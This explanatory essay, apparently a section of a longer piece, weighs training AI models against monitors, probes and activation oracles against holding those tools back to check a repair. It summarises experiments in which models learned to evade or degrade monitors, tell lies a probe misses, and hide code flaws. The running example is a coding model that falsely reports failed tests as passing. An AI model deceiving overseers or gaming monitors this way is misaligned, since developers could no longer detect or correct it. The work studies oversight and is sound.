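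The engineer's case is the reverse, since the company trained its model to lower a probe's score. In the Aether experiment, training against a probe degraded all four language-model monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. The researchers have little confidence in this comparison because the margins of error were wide. They also can't explain why training against some proxies degraded them less than it degraded others.

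Most proxies also degraded slightly in the control runs, which had no penalty. The researchers think this happened because the mix of answers changed as the model cheated more. They subtracted this drift from the other results, which is the right way to isolate the effect of using a proxy in training. But the engineer will face the full degradation, including the part that ordinary training would have caused anyway.

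To estimate what would happen if a model got past a strong monitor, the researchers compared how the monitors' scores changed across runs. For each point that the DeepSeek monitor's average score for cheating answers fell, Haiku 3's fell by about a point or more. The estimate is an extrapolation, because the DeepSeek monitor's scores never fell far. If the pattern held for larger falls, a held-back weak monitor would be a poor check on a model trained against a strong one, because failures that got past the strong monitor would probably get past the weak one as well.

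Joshua Clymer, who wrote one of the project proposals behind the experiment, has suggested that strong monitors might hold up because a detection tool probably can't lose all its accuracy in a few training steps, and might need many hundreds. If the tool stays accurate during those steps, the model would have to pass through a stretch in which cheating earns less reward than honesty, and training tends to move away from such stretches. Nobody has shown that this is why the DeepSeek monitor did well.

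Across the runs, evasion spread from one proxy to another more than degradation did. The researchers weren't sure how much weight to give this result. If it is correct, many held-out methods would remain useful after a repair as long as the developer found new thresholds for them.

### The run in which the strongest monitor lost ground

In one run, the researchers trained the model against Haiku 3 reading the chain of thought and the code. They held back the DeepSeek monitor, which read the same text. Over the run, the DeepSeek monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. At the start it put about one pair of answers in 250 in the wrong order, and by the end nearly one in five.

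That change is larger than it looks from the AUROC. Suppose the two sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and a developer sets the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest answers. The monitor then catches 98 per cent of cheating answers at a d′ of 3.75 and 35 per cent at a d′ of 1.25.

The other proxies did worse. The d′ of Haiku 3 and of both probes fell to around zero, the level of guessing. Haiku 3 failed because it ended up giving cheating answers scores near zero, and the probes failed because they gave high scores to everything, including honest answers. The DeepSeek monitor also got worse because it gave higher scores to honest answers. By the researchers' definitions, the model had evaded and degraded Haiku 3 but only degraded the DeepSeek monitor.

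If a held-out method flags honest and dishonest sessions alike, someone using it to confirm a repair learns nothing about whether the repair worked, but she would probably notice that something was wrong with the method. If it gives dishonest sessions low scores, the results falsely indicate that the repair has worked.

### What a frozen copy of the model rules out

The researchers ran their probes on a fixed copy of the original model, not on the model they were training. They gave the copy the text written by the model in training, asked a follow-up question about whether the answer was cheating, and applied the probes to the resulting activations. A probe's score could therefore change only if the text changed.

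A held-out probe can normally get worse for two reasons. The model might be writing different text, or it might be storing the same information along a different direction in its activations, which the probe doesn't read. The earlier experiments with frozen and refreshed probes showed that the second happens even without any pressure on a probe. The researchers ruled it out here by using a copy of the model whose activations never shifted, which means the probes got worse because the answers had changed.

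The same choice limits what we can learn from the experiment about interpretability. All six proxies used only the text that the trained model wrote, so the two probes were in effect text classifiers built from an older model's activations. It isn't very surprising that changes in the text affected all six. A probe or an oracle that reads the repaired model's own activations might detect something the text doesn't contain, or shifted representations might make it less accurate, in addition to the changes in text. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

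Another reason for caution is that the researchers used one starting model and one programming environment. They trained a few dozen models across several conditions, and warn against placing high confidence in any single number. They also didn't test the tools that AI companies would probably use as a final check, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, though they plan to test natural-language autoencoders.

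They advise anyone relying on a held-out proxy to have some reason, from experiment or theory, to believe that training won't degrade it. They think a developer who trains against language-model monitors and evaluates with probes, or the reverse, will often be fine. But before running the experiment, they couldn't have predicted even whether training against one would help or harm the other.

### Held-out probes that read the trained model

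In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried to make the small open model Gemma-3-1B less toxic in its replies to abusive online comments. They ran linear probes on the trained model's own activations. They trained each probe on 500 replies, which they had labelled with an ordinary text classifier for toxicity, and all the probes used activations from the same layer.

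One set of experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The original model wrote five replies to each prompt, and a text classifier, one probe, or the average of ten probes determined the best and the worst. Another set of experiments trained the model to imitate toxic comments, with or without a penalty from the probes in the loss. This simulated a company that wants to use raw internet text without its model picking up the tone.

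After training, Wehner and Fritz measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of two held-out probes fitted earlier on separate data, and of two new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Probes fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
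| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies to 22 or 23 per cent of the prompts. Training against probes with DPO cut that rate by more than a third and left all the probes accurate. In the imitation runs, toxicity rose well above the original level despite the probe penalty, and the probes used in training lost a little accuracy.

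The first row is the most unexpected. The held-out probes did worst when a text classifier did the scoring, even though the model wasn't trained against any probe. This agrees with the Aether finding that training against a weak text monitor can degrade probes, and here the probes were reading the model's own activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when a probe does the scoring, the model has to keep representing whatever distinguishes better answers from worse ones, an incentive that a text classifier doesn't create.

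The experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation, that the probes look worse partly because their labels became worse. Wehner and Fritz used the same text classifier to label replies for the probes, to measure toxicity, and to train the model in that first row, and this training could have made the classifier's judgements less reliable.

Wehner and Fritz also ran each experiment only once and counted toxic replies on only 100 prompts, so the gap between 11 and 15 per cent could easily be chance. They conclude that fitting new probes after training usually restores accuracy, which makes holding probes back largely unnecessary. The first row of their results is an exception, with the new probes scoring 0.770, lower than the old held-out ones. New probes also need labelled examples, which are easy to get for toxicity but hard to get for deception.

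Ten probes seem to protect better than one, at least in the DPO runs, where the AUROC of the held-out probes rose from 0.938 to 0.994. The ten had quite different weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. But both they and the held-out probes came from the same layer, the same kind of example and the same labels. The held-out probes would not count as held out under Kokotajlo's condition, so their high scores are weak evidence about a method that works differently.

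Wehner and Fritz also found a version of evasion without degradation. They believe imitation training with a probe penalty lowered all the probe's scores, but toxic replies still scored higher than harmless ones, so a lower threshold would recover much of the accuracy.

### When a lie detector in training produces honesty

A held-out method is needed only if the repair fails, so it helps to know what makes failure likely. Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They created about 65,000 examples, each with a question, some background facts, an honest answer and a lie that contradicted the facts. They fitted a probe to 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

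Cundy and Gleave simulated human raters who gave an undetected lie 2 points, an honest answer 1 and a lie caught by the probe −1. The raters therefore picked an undetected lie over the truth about 73 per cent of the time, and the model could score highest by telling lies that the probe would miss. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these preferences and used a separate language model, which agreed with human judges 91 per cent of the time, to count Llama's lies.

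How often the model lied depended heavily on the training method. With DPO, which uses only answers written in advance, it lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic levels of probe accuracy. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model generates its own answers and learns from their rewards, the lying rate depended on the share of lies that the probe caught. In one run, the probe caught 95 per cent of lies and 8 per cent of the model's answers were lies. In another, the probe caught 57 per cent and 93 per cent of the answers were lies. The lying rate changed sharply at a detection rate of about 70 to 75 per cent.

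A penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also helped. With a probe that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying to nearly zero, while under a weak one about 90 per cent of answers were lies that the probe didn't flag. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong penalty would be practical in the largest training runs, where developers tend to set the penalty lower and lower.

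In the runs that failed, most lies scored below the threshold used in training. Many still scored much higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but would also have raised more false alarms. The toxicity study and many of the Aether runs showed the same pattern, which suggests that reducing a detector's score to pass or fail loses information. As in the Aether experiment, though, the scores came from the original model's activations, so nobody tested whether the probe would have worked on the trained model's activations.

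Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, training methods with less exploration, and additional held-out monitoring. They did not test a held-out detector, but their results indirectly support held-out monitoring because the outcome changed abruptly with the probe's accuracy. If the engineer overestimates how many lies her probe catches, its accuracy could be below the level where the outcome changes, and its scores would not show this.

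Both studies found that a stronger proxy in training makes honesty more likely. An accurate probe tends to produce a successful repair, which needs little checking, while a less accurate one tends to produce the failures that a held-out method has to find. The Aether results suggest that these less accurate proxies are also the most likely to spoil the held-out method, so it may fail in the cases where the proposal needs it.

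### A case in which the held-out monitor survived

The strongest evidence on the other side is Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve programming contest problems while hiding a deliberate flaw in the code. They trained three versions of the model, each against a different monitor, and scored every version with all three monitors.

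One monitor read only the final code with its comments removed. Another read the model's reasoning and its final code. The third flagged a solution if either of the others did. All three were based on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the researchers set the thresholds so that each would wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest solutions. They tested whether longer reasoning made the model better at hiding working flaws, to find out whether reasoning could help with a harmful task without being detected.

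The version trained against the code monitor improved with more reasoning, but it still discussed the hidden flaws at length in that reasoning. The version trained against the reasoning monitor learned to get past it but still failed against the code monitor, which was not used in its training. When the researchers trained the model against both, longer reasoning gave it no advantage.

This seems to contradict the Aether experiment, in which lower scores from Haiku 3 on one version of the text carried over to the other. The strength of the monitor may explain the difference, since the Anthropic researchers also tried Haiku 3 as a monitor and found it too weak to give interesting results. The two Anthropic monitors also shared less text than Aether's pair, because the code monitor didn't see the comments, so they may have been more independent even though both used the same language model.

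The contrast with Drori and colleagues' results is harder to explain by strength. Penalising answers removed the relevant information from the chain of thought in their tasks, but the Anthropic model trained against a code monitor kept writing about its flaws. This is probably because hiding a subtle flaw in working code takes a lot of reasoning, whereas a model can use a hint without mentioning it. Drori and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that their results concern behaviour the model didn't need to write down to complete the task, and that they don't contradict earlier work in which it did.

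This is discouraging in the case of the coding model. It needs almost no reasoning to report that a failed test passed, so it could stop mentioning this in its chain of thought and still do it just as well. The chain of thought would be a better held-out check for a model suspected of planning something complicated.

Anthropic's researchers used several orders of magnitude less computing power than a commercial training run, and caution against drawing conclusions about such runs. They still advise against training on reasoning monitors in production. All the studies here are limited in scale to some degree, since the models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, apart from Sonnet 3.7, whose size Anthropic has not published. Cundy and Gleave point out that probes become more accurate in larger models, but that larger models also learn from fewer examples, so they might exploit a detector's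 rare mistakes sooner.

### Measuring the spillover directly

A participant in the discussion under *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed a test closer to the engineer's situation. Researchers would take the AuditBench models, which have planted behaviours, and train them against one detection method. They would then measure how much less often the models showed the behaviour, and how much worse the other methods had become at detecting it when it still occurred. Repeating this for each method would give a table showing how much training against it spoils the others.

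For their next experiments, the Aether researchers are considering a more practical measure than the change in d′. They might report how often a held-out proxy, used at the end of training, would miss a model that was still cheating. The engineer needs to know this miss rate on failed repairs. Comparing it with the miss rate on the same models before the repair would separate the misses caused by training from those the method would have made anyway.

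## When would it be better to use every method in the repair?

There may be less reason to hold methods back if training against one can weaken the others. An activation oracle kept out of the repair can't contribute to it, and may be less reliable by the time the engineer uses it. Some researchers think she could do better by training on it, even though it would then no longer work as a check.

### The odds after a pass

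The clearest argument for this is in the 2025 reply to MacDermott. Let A mean that a model is aligned and T that it passes a test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

odds of A after a pass = [P(T | A) / P(T | not A)] × odds of A before the test

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and the odds before the test are another way of writing the base rate. MacDermott was worried about the fraction, because training on a test makes it easier for misaligned models to pass. But training on the test may also produce more aligned models, which raises the odds before the test, and the product of the two is what matters.

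MacDermott's developer had a base rate of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. With a likelihood ratio of 9, a model that passes the test has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. Suppose that training on the test raises the base rate to 40 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3, but cuts the ratio to 2. The odds after a pass are then 4 to 3, or 57 per cent, slightly better than the 50 per cent she would get by holding the test back. If the ratio falls to 1, a pass is no evidence of alignment, and the chance stays at 40 per cent. Because training multiplies the odds before the test by six, it improves the odds after a pass only if the ratio stays above 1.5, a sixth of its original value.

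The number of attempts also matters. In the reply's example, each training run costs $10 billion, and a company might be willing to discard only a few. The table shows what happens if the developer trains up to three models and releases the first that passes. It assumes that the attempts are independent and that 90 per cent of aligned models pass, except in the last two rows, where every model passes.

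| Strategy | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Releases an aligned model | Releases a misaligned model | Releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the test back | 10% | 9 | 50% | 22% | 22% | 55% |
| Train on it, and the test gets weaker | 40% | 2 | 57% | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Train on it, and the test becomes useless | 40% | 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
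| Train on it, and models only learn to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Training on the test (second row) makes the developer more than twice as likely to release an aligned model as holding it back (first row), but also nearly twice as likely to release a misaligned one. Holding the test back protects her mainly because, more than half the time, she then releases no model. That protection disappears if the company would release the third model even after it had failed. She would then release an aligned model 23 per cent of the time if she held the test back and 55 per cent if she trained on it.

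MacDermott expected something like the last row. The reply objects that even if a passing misaligned model lies close to every failing one, where training ends up also depends on the rest of the objective. If the failing model's loss on the rest of the objective is already ten units lower, a one-unit penalty probably won't make much difference. If the two models' losses there are equal, the penalty may well be enough to change the outcome.

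Timing could also matter, because a model's values may become fixed early in training. A test that a capable model could easily fake might therefore still be useful for steering a weak one. The reply describes a developer who asks weak models whether they are aligned, keeps one that answers yes, and continues to penalise other answers as the model becomes more capable. Nearly every model trained this way would end up answering yes, which makes the question useless as a test, but more of the models might be aligned. This is speculative, and it applies better to a new model than to a repair. The coding model had already learned to write false reports before the company began retraining it.

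A badly chosen proxy can even push the ratio below 1, so that passing becomes evidence of misalignment. If developers reward a model for confessing very few mistakes, a mostly honest model that makes some mistakes will do worse than a dishonest one that never admits any. The company would make this error if it penalised the coding model whenever it reported a failed test.

The engineer can't tell from the probe which row she is in. If the model falsely reports on its code, she can rerun the tests, so she could use every interpretability method in the repair and still find out whether it had worked. She couldn't do that for a tendency she has no way to check, such as giving slightly worse advice on some subjects.

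### Ordinary training already uses proxies

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda points out that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its chain of thought, and hardly anyone trains on its internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for this convention and thinks the right rule depends on facts nobody has established yet. He also thinks internals could help developers specify things that are hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model did the right thing only because it knew it was being watched.

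He doubts that developers would lose much of a test set by using every method in the repair. In February 2026 he wrote that he didn't trust any lie detectors, and that Anthropic had only very recently begun to mention interpretability in the reports it publishes with new models. He considered those uses experimental and didn't think the safety conclusions depended on them. He was in effect questioning whether the table's first-row ratio of 9 was realistic, and a method with a ratio of 1.2 is hardly worth holding back.

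Nanda gives a condition for when training on internals is likely to work. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust, because training will push the model to get around it. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. An engineer can use this to decide whether to fix the rewards before adding more methods to the training objective. While false reports still earn more reward than honest ones, adding methods will mostly teach the model to get past more methods. Once honest reports earn as much, even a mediocre probe may be enough to make training favour honesty.

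He also guesses that the purpose of the training matters. Using internals to make a model write tidier code would probably do little harm to later audits, but using them to make it safe might do more. A repair for lying falls in the riskier category because it trains directly on the property the audit will look for.

### Could enough different methods make honesty the easiest thing to learn?

The 2026 post that Kokotajlo commented on goes further than Nanda. Its author suggests that if developers train against several strong and varied proxies at once, the misbehaviour that gets past all of them may be so hard to learn that the model becomes honest instead. This could work even if each proxy misses a lot on its own, as long as training can't easily reach the small set of behaviours that all of them miss.

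One sketch of this approach is based on Anthropic's experiment with hidden flaws in code. The researchers had asked the model to hide flaws, so the result suggests that a model has trouble evading two monitors at once, but it doesn't show that the training made the model honest.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (williawa, 2026) gives a more detailed reason for optimism. Suppose a model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as cheating. Very few of the other 16 will be cheating, so rewarding them mostly rewards honest work. Reinforcement learning amplifies existing variation, and most of the variation in the probe's score comes from whether the model cheated.

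This works at the start of training, but it may not last. If 15 of the 16 rewarded answers are honest and one is cheating that the probe missed, the proportions stay about the same as long as both kinds earn the same reward. But suppose honest work earns 0.6 on average, the most it could in the Aether experiment, and undetected cheating earns 1. In a simple model where each kind of answer grows in proportion to its reward, undetected cheating gains on honest work by a factor of 1.67 per round and overtakes it in the sixth. A more accurate probe would delay this, but preventing it requires changing the rewards. williawa also accepts that the argument probably fails for a superintelligent model that is trying to defeat the probe.

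More methods would reduce the number of undetected cheating answers at the start, as long as the methods don't share a blind spot.

Besides the comparison with parents, the post draws one with adults, who judge their lives by measures such as income, status and friendships, and change what they do to improve them. Some do well on the measures they chose but are still unhappy and don't know what went wrong. Others balance the measures better. The author found the comparison somewhat encouraging but thought it could go either way.

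The odds formula can be used to compare holding back the last method with training on it. Suppose that training against some methods has raised the base rate to 40 per cent, and the engineer has held back one more with a ratio of 9. If the model passes, the odds that it has been repaired are 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. If spillover has reduced the ratio to 4, the odds are 8 to 3, or 73 per cent. If she trained on this method too, she would have nothing left to check with, so the base rate itself would have to reach 86 per cent, or 73 per cent in the spillover case, for her to do as well. It is therefore better to hold back a method that adds little to the repair, unless it is almost useless as a test.

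She can also use a method in the repair without penalising the model for its score on that method. The post suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, then training the misaligned model on the principles it violated. A commenter on williawa's post proposes that developers stop training when an interpretability measure of cheating rises, find and fix the tasks that rewarded cheating, and restart from before the rise. Training would then never reward the model for evading the measure, so undetected cheating would arise only by chance. But the developers would still fix only the tasks they found through the measure.

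*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers train on interpretability methods last, with no training for new capabilities during or after that stage. They would run their evaluations on the version from before that stage and trust the new version no more than the old one. This might make a good model better, but it doesn't help the engineer confirm a repair, because the old version of her model is the one that lies.

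### Byrnes's exception

Steven Byrnes defends a much narrower kind of training on internals in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with Mowshowitz that training language models on their internals in a straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without the same problem. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must be responding to something inside the brain's learned picture of the world.

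Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his account, the brain updates its beliefs according to how well they predict what happens, and its desires according to reward. The reward system uses the beliefs as input but doesn't directly change them, so it creates no direct pressure for them to become unreadable. A language model stores both in the same weights, so penalizing a probe's output can change the representations the probe measures.

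A week or so after publishing, he added a correction. A system might already have two plans for deceiving people, one that sets off a deception probe and one that doesn't. His design wouldn't create the second plan, but if the system happened to try it, the reward would make it more likely to do so again. He also says that human compassion is less robust in practice than it looks on paper, and that the approach may not work at all.

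A commenter suggested using a technique called gradient routing to send a probe's updates only to the weights responsible for desires, but conceded that such weights may not exist. Until somebody builds a model with this separation, Byrnes's argument gives the engineer no reason to train the coding model on her oracle.

### Who has to prove what

Nanda had called objecting to proxies only when they come from a model's internals an isolated demand for rigour. Bronson Schoen, another researcher, disagreed in a comment under the post. He thinks the argument depends on having a detector that developers don't train against. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought that led to it, and then the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad signs disappear, the obvious possibility is that the problem remains but no longer shows there, and they have nothing further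 back to check. The experiments by Drori and colleagues weaken his point about training on behaviour, since penalising answers also changed the chain of thought, but they strengthen his worry about losing detectors.

He also said that, in his experience, AI companies invert the burden of proof by assuming that a useful technique is harmless until someone shows that it isn't. He said that OpenAI had to write a whole paper to make the case that training on the chain of thought can hide misbehaviour. He expected that if a technique seemed to solve reward hacking by training against an internal detector, companies would use it by default, even without a held-out detector they could trust.

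Nanda replied that this argument depended heavily on the phrase "held out detector". If training breaks linear probes, non-linear probes might still work, and if it breaks all probes, activation oracles might still work. He was afraid of making promising research taboo because of untested assumptions. He also thought outsiders could easily show that a technique hides misbehaviour, but that to condemn it they would also need to show either that it fails at its job or that the interpretability tool it breaks is useful. He said people had already found the chain of thought useful, whereas the only important use anyone had shown for model internals was in probes that detect misuse.

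Nanda and Schoen are partly discussing different decisions. Nanda is defending research on these techniques and doesn't expect any company to use them in its main training runs soon, while Schoen is worried about what companies will do with the results. One can agree with both by running the experiments but not using the techniques on an important model until the experiments show that a held-out method still works after the techniques are applied.

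Kokotajlo accepts more of Nanda's premise than Schoen does. He sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour and not on the chain of thought. He still insists on a held-out test, but he and the post's author disagree about how much that test is worth. The post's author would consider making the evaluation more similar to the training if that let developers remove much more bad behaviour. A commenter replied that anyone giving up held-out checks entirely should admit that the situation is desperate.

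The author asked for detailed stories of how training on proxies could produce misbehaviour that is hard to detect. The same commenter objected that if developers optimise hard against a new proxy, the obvious story is that the problem is still there and the proxy no longer shows it. The author agreed that the request had been too vague, but maintained that some training set-ups may not lead to hidden misbehaviour by default.

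### Goodfire

The argument became practical in February 2026, when Goodfire announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, explained how the company hoped to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang will get better at maths and also start talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the weight update into parts that correspond to recognisable features, and wants to keep the maths and discard the slang.

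McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate component from each update fails because the model finds another way to learn it. He also accepts that naive training against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. Goodfire's alternative is to avoid pushing against what the data teaches, which he calls not fighting backprop, the algorithm that computes the updates. For example, when Prasad and colleagues used probes as a reward to reduce invented details, they ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model. McGrath reports that this held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect invented facts when run on the trained model.

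He acknowledges that training on interpretability conflicts with using it as a test set, and proposes using different tools for each. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. A developer has to evaluate a finished model thoroughly only once, so that evaluation can use activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model at length. He describes all the possible solutions as hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them near a major training run.

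Critics were not reassured, and one of them, in the discussion thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, described Goodfire as a lab whose whole value proposition was to measure misalignment with interpretability and then train against the measurement. McGrath replied that in a risky situation, such as training a leading company's next model, he would endorse this only with a strong solution for separating training from testing. He thought those companies were unlikely to be customers anyway, because there are very few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could cut Goodfire out and build the technique itself. He declined to promise never to sell to them, partly because Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools or a training method that had met his standard.

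The critic welcomed the answer and agreed that dividing the tools might help. But the critic pointed to the non-disparagement agreements that Goodfire had asked employees to sign, and didn't think it was the best company to study the risks. McGrath said the agreements were no longer in Goodfire's default paperwork. Nanda thought training on internals was just one of several directions at Goodfire and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. The critic still doubted it, because McGrath complains in the essay that developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust and try again. The critic saw that slow loop as one of the main reasons to believe nobody is optimising a model's internals to look good.

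In *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), Satya Benson asked whether choosing among the parts of an update differs from penalising a probe's score. One reply was that it would differ only if researchers could identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand.

Later results from Fel and colleagues partly support both sides. Training through a probe ruined the probe, while using its score only as a reward mostly did not. But these results cover only probes, and McGrath's plan depends on activation oracles and investigating agents staying reliable after training on other tools. He thinks the tools can differ only so much, because the most successful ones so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. He is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can pick up a wider range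 of representations.

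## How could the methods be divided, and how often can the reserved ones be used?

McGrath's plan to train with some tools and evaluate with others leaves the developer to decide which tools to use for each purpose, what counts as a pass, and what happens when a repair fails. It would be better to make these decisions before the first retraining run, because afterwards everyone involved will know which choices suit them.

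### Three jobs for the methods

One proposal for dividing the methods comes from the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 post by Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Hubinger argues that more capable models will get better at acting aligned in tests, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about it. He therefore wants developers to use interpretability as a feedback loop, for example by watching for signs of misalignment during training. One commenter warned that training on such signals was probably Mowshowitz's forbidden technique, and another replied that a detector is pointless if nobody acts on it.

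That commenter ranked the ways of acting on a detector's results by how much they pressure the model to hide from it. Training on the detector's score and choosing between training methods by their scores create the most pressure. Working out what went wrong inside the model and changing the training to fix it creates less, as does stopping and trying a different kind of AI years later.

The commenter's view, which they called a complicated mess, amounts to a three-way split. Developers would train on almost none of their methods, unless they had a great many whose errors were not strongly correlated. They would use some methods to choose between training approaches and reserve the best ones for raising the alarm if the alignment work was failing.

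A researcher at Redwood Research calls this "iterating" against a detector, meaning that the developer tries several plausible fixes and keeps the one that gets the best result from the detector. The researcher concedes that this makes the detector less likely to work, potentially much less, but thinks some detectors could be robust enough to withstand it.

For the coding model, the engineer could divide her methods like this:

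| Job | Methods | How often she uses them | What the results may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Deception probe, sparse autoencoder | As often as she likes | The design of the repair |
| Comparing candidate repairs | Jacobian lens, new coding tasks with the tests rerun | Once per candidate | Which candidate goes forward |
| Final confirmation | Activation oracle, long coding sessions that nobody has used before | Once, if possible | Whether the company releases the model |

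The probe is in the first row because it found the problem, and the other three interpretability methods come from different groups. But all four read activations, so the engineer should reserve some coding sessions as well as a method, including long sessions in which nobody seems likely to rerun the tests.

### Whether to reserve the strongest method

The commenter would reserve the best methods for the final check. This check also happens rarely, so it can use methods that take too much computing power or expert time to run on every candidate.

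Suppose the engineer has a strong method with a likelihood ratio of 9 and a weak one with a ratio of 3, and that repairs guided by the weak method work 40 per cent of the time, which is odds of 2 to 3. If she reserves the strong method for the check, the odds formula puts the odds that the repair worked, after a pass, at 2/3 × 9, or 6 to 1. If she instead repairs with the strong method and checks with the weak one, her repairs would have to work 67 per cent of the time, or odds of 2 to 1, for a pass to give the same result.

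A method that explains why the model lies might do that, for instance by identifying a faulty batch of training data. A method that only produces a score probably wouldn't, because the engineer already has a score from her probe.

In the Aether experiments, training against the weaker monitors damaged the held-back methods more than training against the stronger ones did, which is a reason for caution about using weak methods in the repair. This matters less if the engineer follows the commenter's advice and trains on none of the methods.

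Another reader of Hubinger's post was less worried about using up detectors. This reader found training against probes a particularly exciting direction, and thought developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Hubinger answered that a misaligned model can be dangerous without seizing power, because developers will probably use it to help design its successor, which it could align to itself. If he is right, learning from failures after release is a poor substitute for testing with a reserved method, and holding back the strongest method matters more as models do more AI research.

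If the company runs its activation oracle on every new model and the oracle is the first to detect the lying, the engineer needs a different method for the final check, however good the oracle is.

### Rules to fix before the repair

The company keeps an untouched copy of the unrepaired model and gives the final check to a team that takes no part in the repair. Before any retraining, this team writes down which sessions it will use, which layer's activations the oracle will read, what it will ask, and how it will turn the answers into a verdict. Because an oracle answers in ordinary language, the team could interpret its answers too generously. To limit this, it could adopt Bauer and colleagues' rule of repeating each question and counting only the answers on which most attempts agree.

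The team also sets the threshold for failure in advance. A fixed number may not be enough, because scores can shift during training, as they did in the Aether runs. It is safer to choose a rule that produces the number, such as "the score that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sessions", and reapply it to the repaired model. If the team can't directly tell honest sessions from dishonest ones, it would have to rely on the deliberately flawed models described below.

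One reason to have a separate team run the reserved methods is that people who have spent weeks on a repair want it to have worked. Another is that the repairers can't design the next attempt around results they haven't seen, so the team should report only "pass" or "fail" and keep the transcripts to itself.

The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping a test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. An interpretability method can't stay unused until the end, because someone has to test whether it works on this model and this problem.

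### Positive controls

In a laboratory, a positive control is a sample known to contain what the test is meant to detect. If the test comes back negative on that sample, its negative results on other samples can't be trusted.

The unrepaired coding model is the easiest control to get. Before retraining, the final team runs the oracle on sessions in which this model is known to have lied. If the oracle doesn't detect the lying, it wouldn't detect any that remained after a repair either, and the team needs another method. The team tells the engineer only whether the oracle is usable.

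Passing this test isn't enough, because the retraining may weaken the oracle even if no one trained against it. The team therefore also needs controls made from the repaired model. It trains a copy of that model to misreport its work again and checks whether the oracle detects the misreporting.

Training the copy on plain examples of false reports might only bring back the old pattern of activations, which the oracle could already detect. The engineer fears lying that survived by moving away from that pattern. At least one copy should therefore learn to lie while a penalty keeps its score on her deception probe low. Another could learn from false reports mixed into a lot of ordinary data, since Szablewski and colleagues found that flaws planted in a more realistic way were often harder to interpret.

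A few controls give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. An oracle that missed 10 per cent of flawed copies would still catch 28 in a row slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, so the team needs 29 catches out of 29 to say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 per cent. Ten catches out of ten show only that it is below about 26 per cent, at the same confidence. These figures assume that the copies are independent, but copies made from the same repaired model are not.

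The test should also include harmless models, since an oracle that flags everything would pass every positive control. Treutlein and colleagues included both harmless models and positive controls when they tested Anthropic's audit. A team could also practise on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues released, though most of the behaviours planted in them are not the one the engineer is worried about.

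Controls can also mislead if they are easier to catch than real misalignment, or if the test differs from the real assessment. Redwood Research argued that the auditing games cited in an alignment risk report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview were not clearly representative of the actual assessment, and had failed to catch a model organism about as capable as Mythos. It also said the report doesn't explicitly acknowledge that success at alignment and success at assessing alignment may not be independent. Likewise, if the engineer and the final team share a wrong idea of why the coding model lies, putting them in separate offices won't help.

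Hubinger also suggests using flawed models to practise repairs. Developers know what is wrong with a model organism, so they can try one repair after another on it and measure each result directly. He suspects that the strongest evidence for a training method will eventually have to come from such tests. The engineer could do most of her trial and error on organisms that lie about their work, and try only the most successful repair on the real model. She would then need the reserved method to check one repair instead of ten.

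### What to do when the check fails

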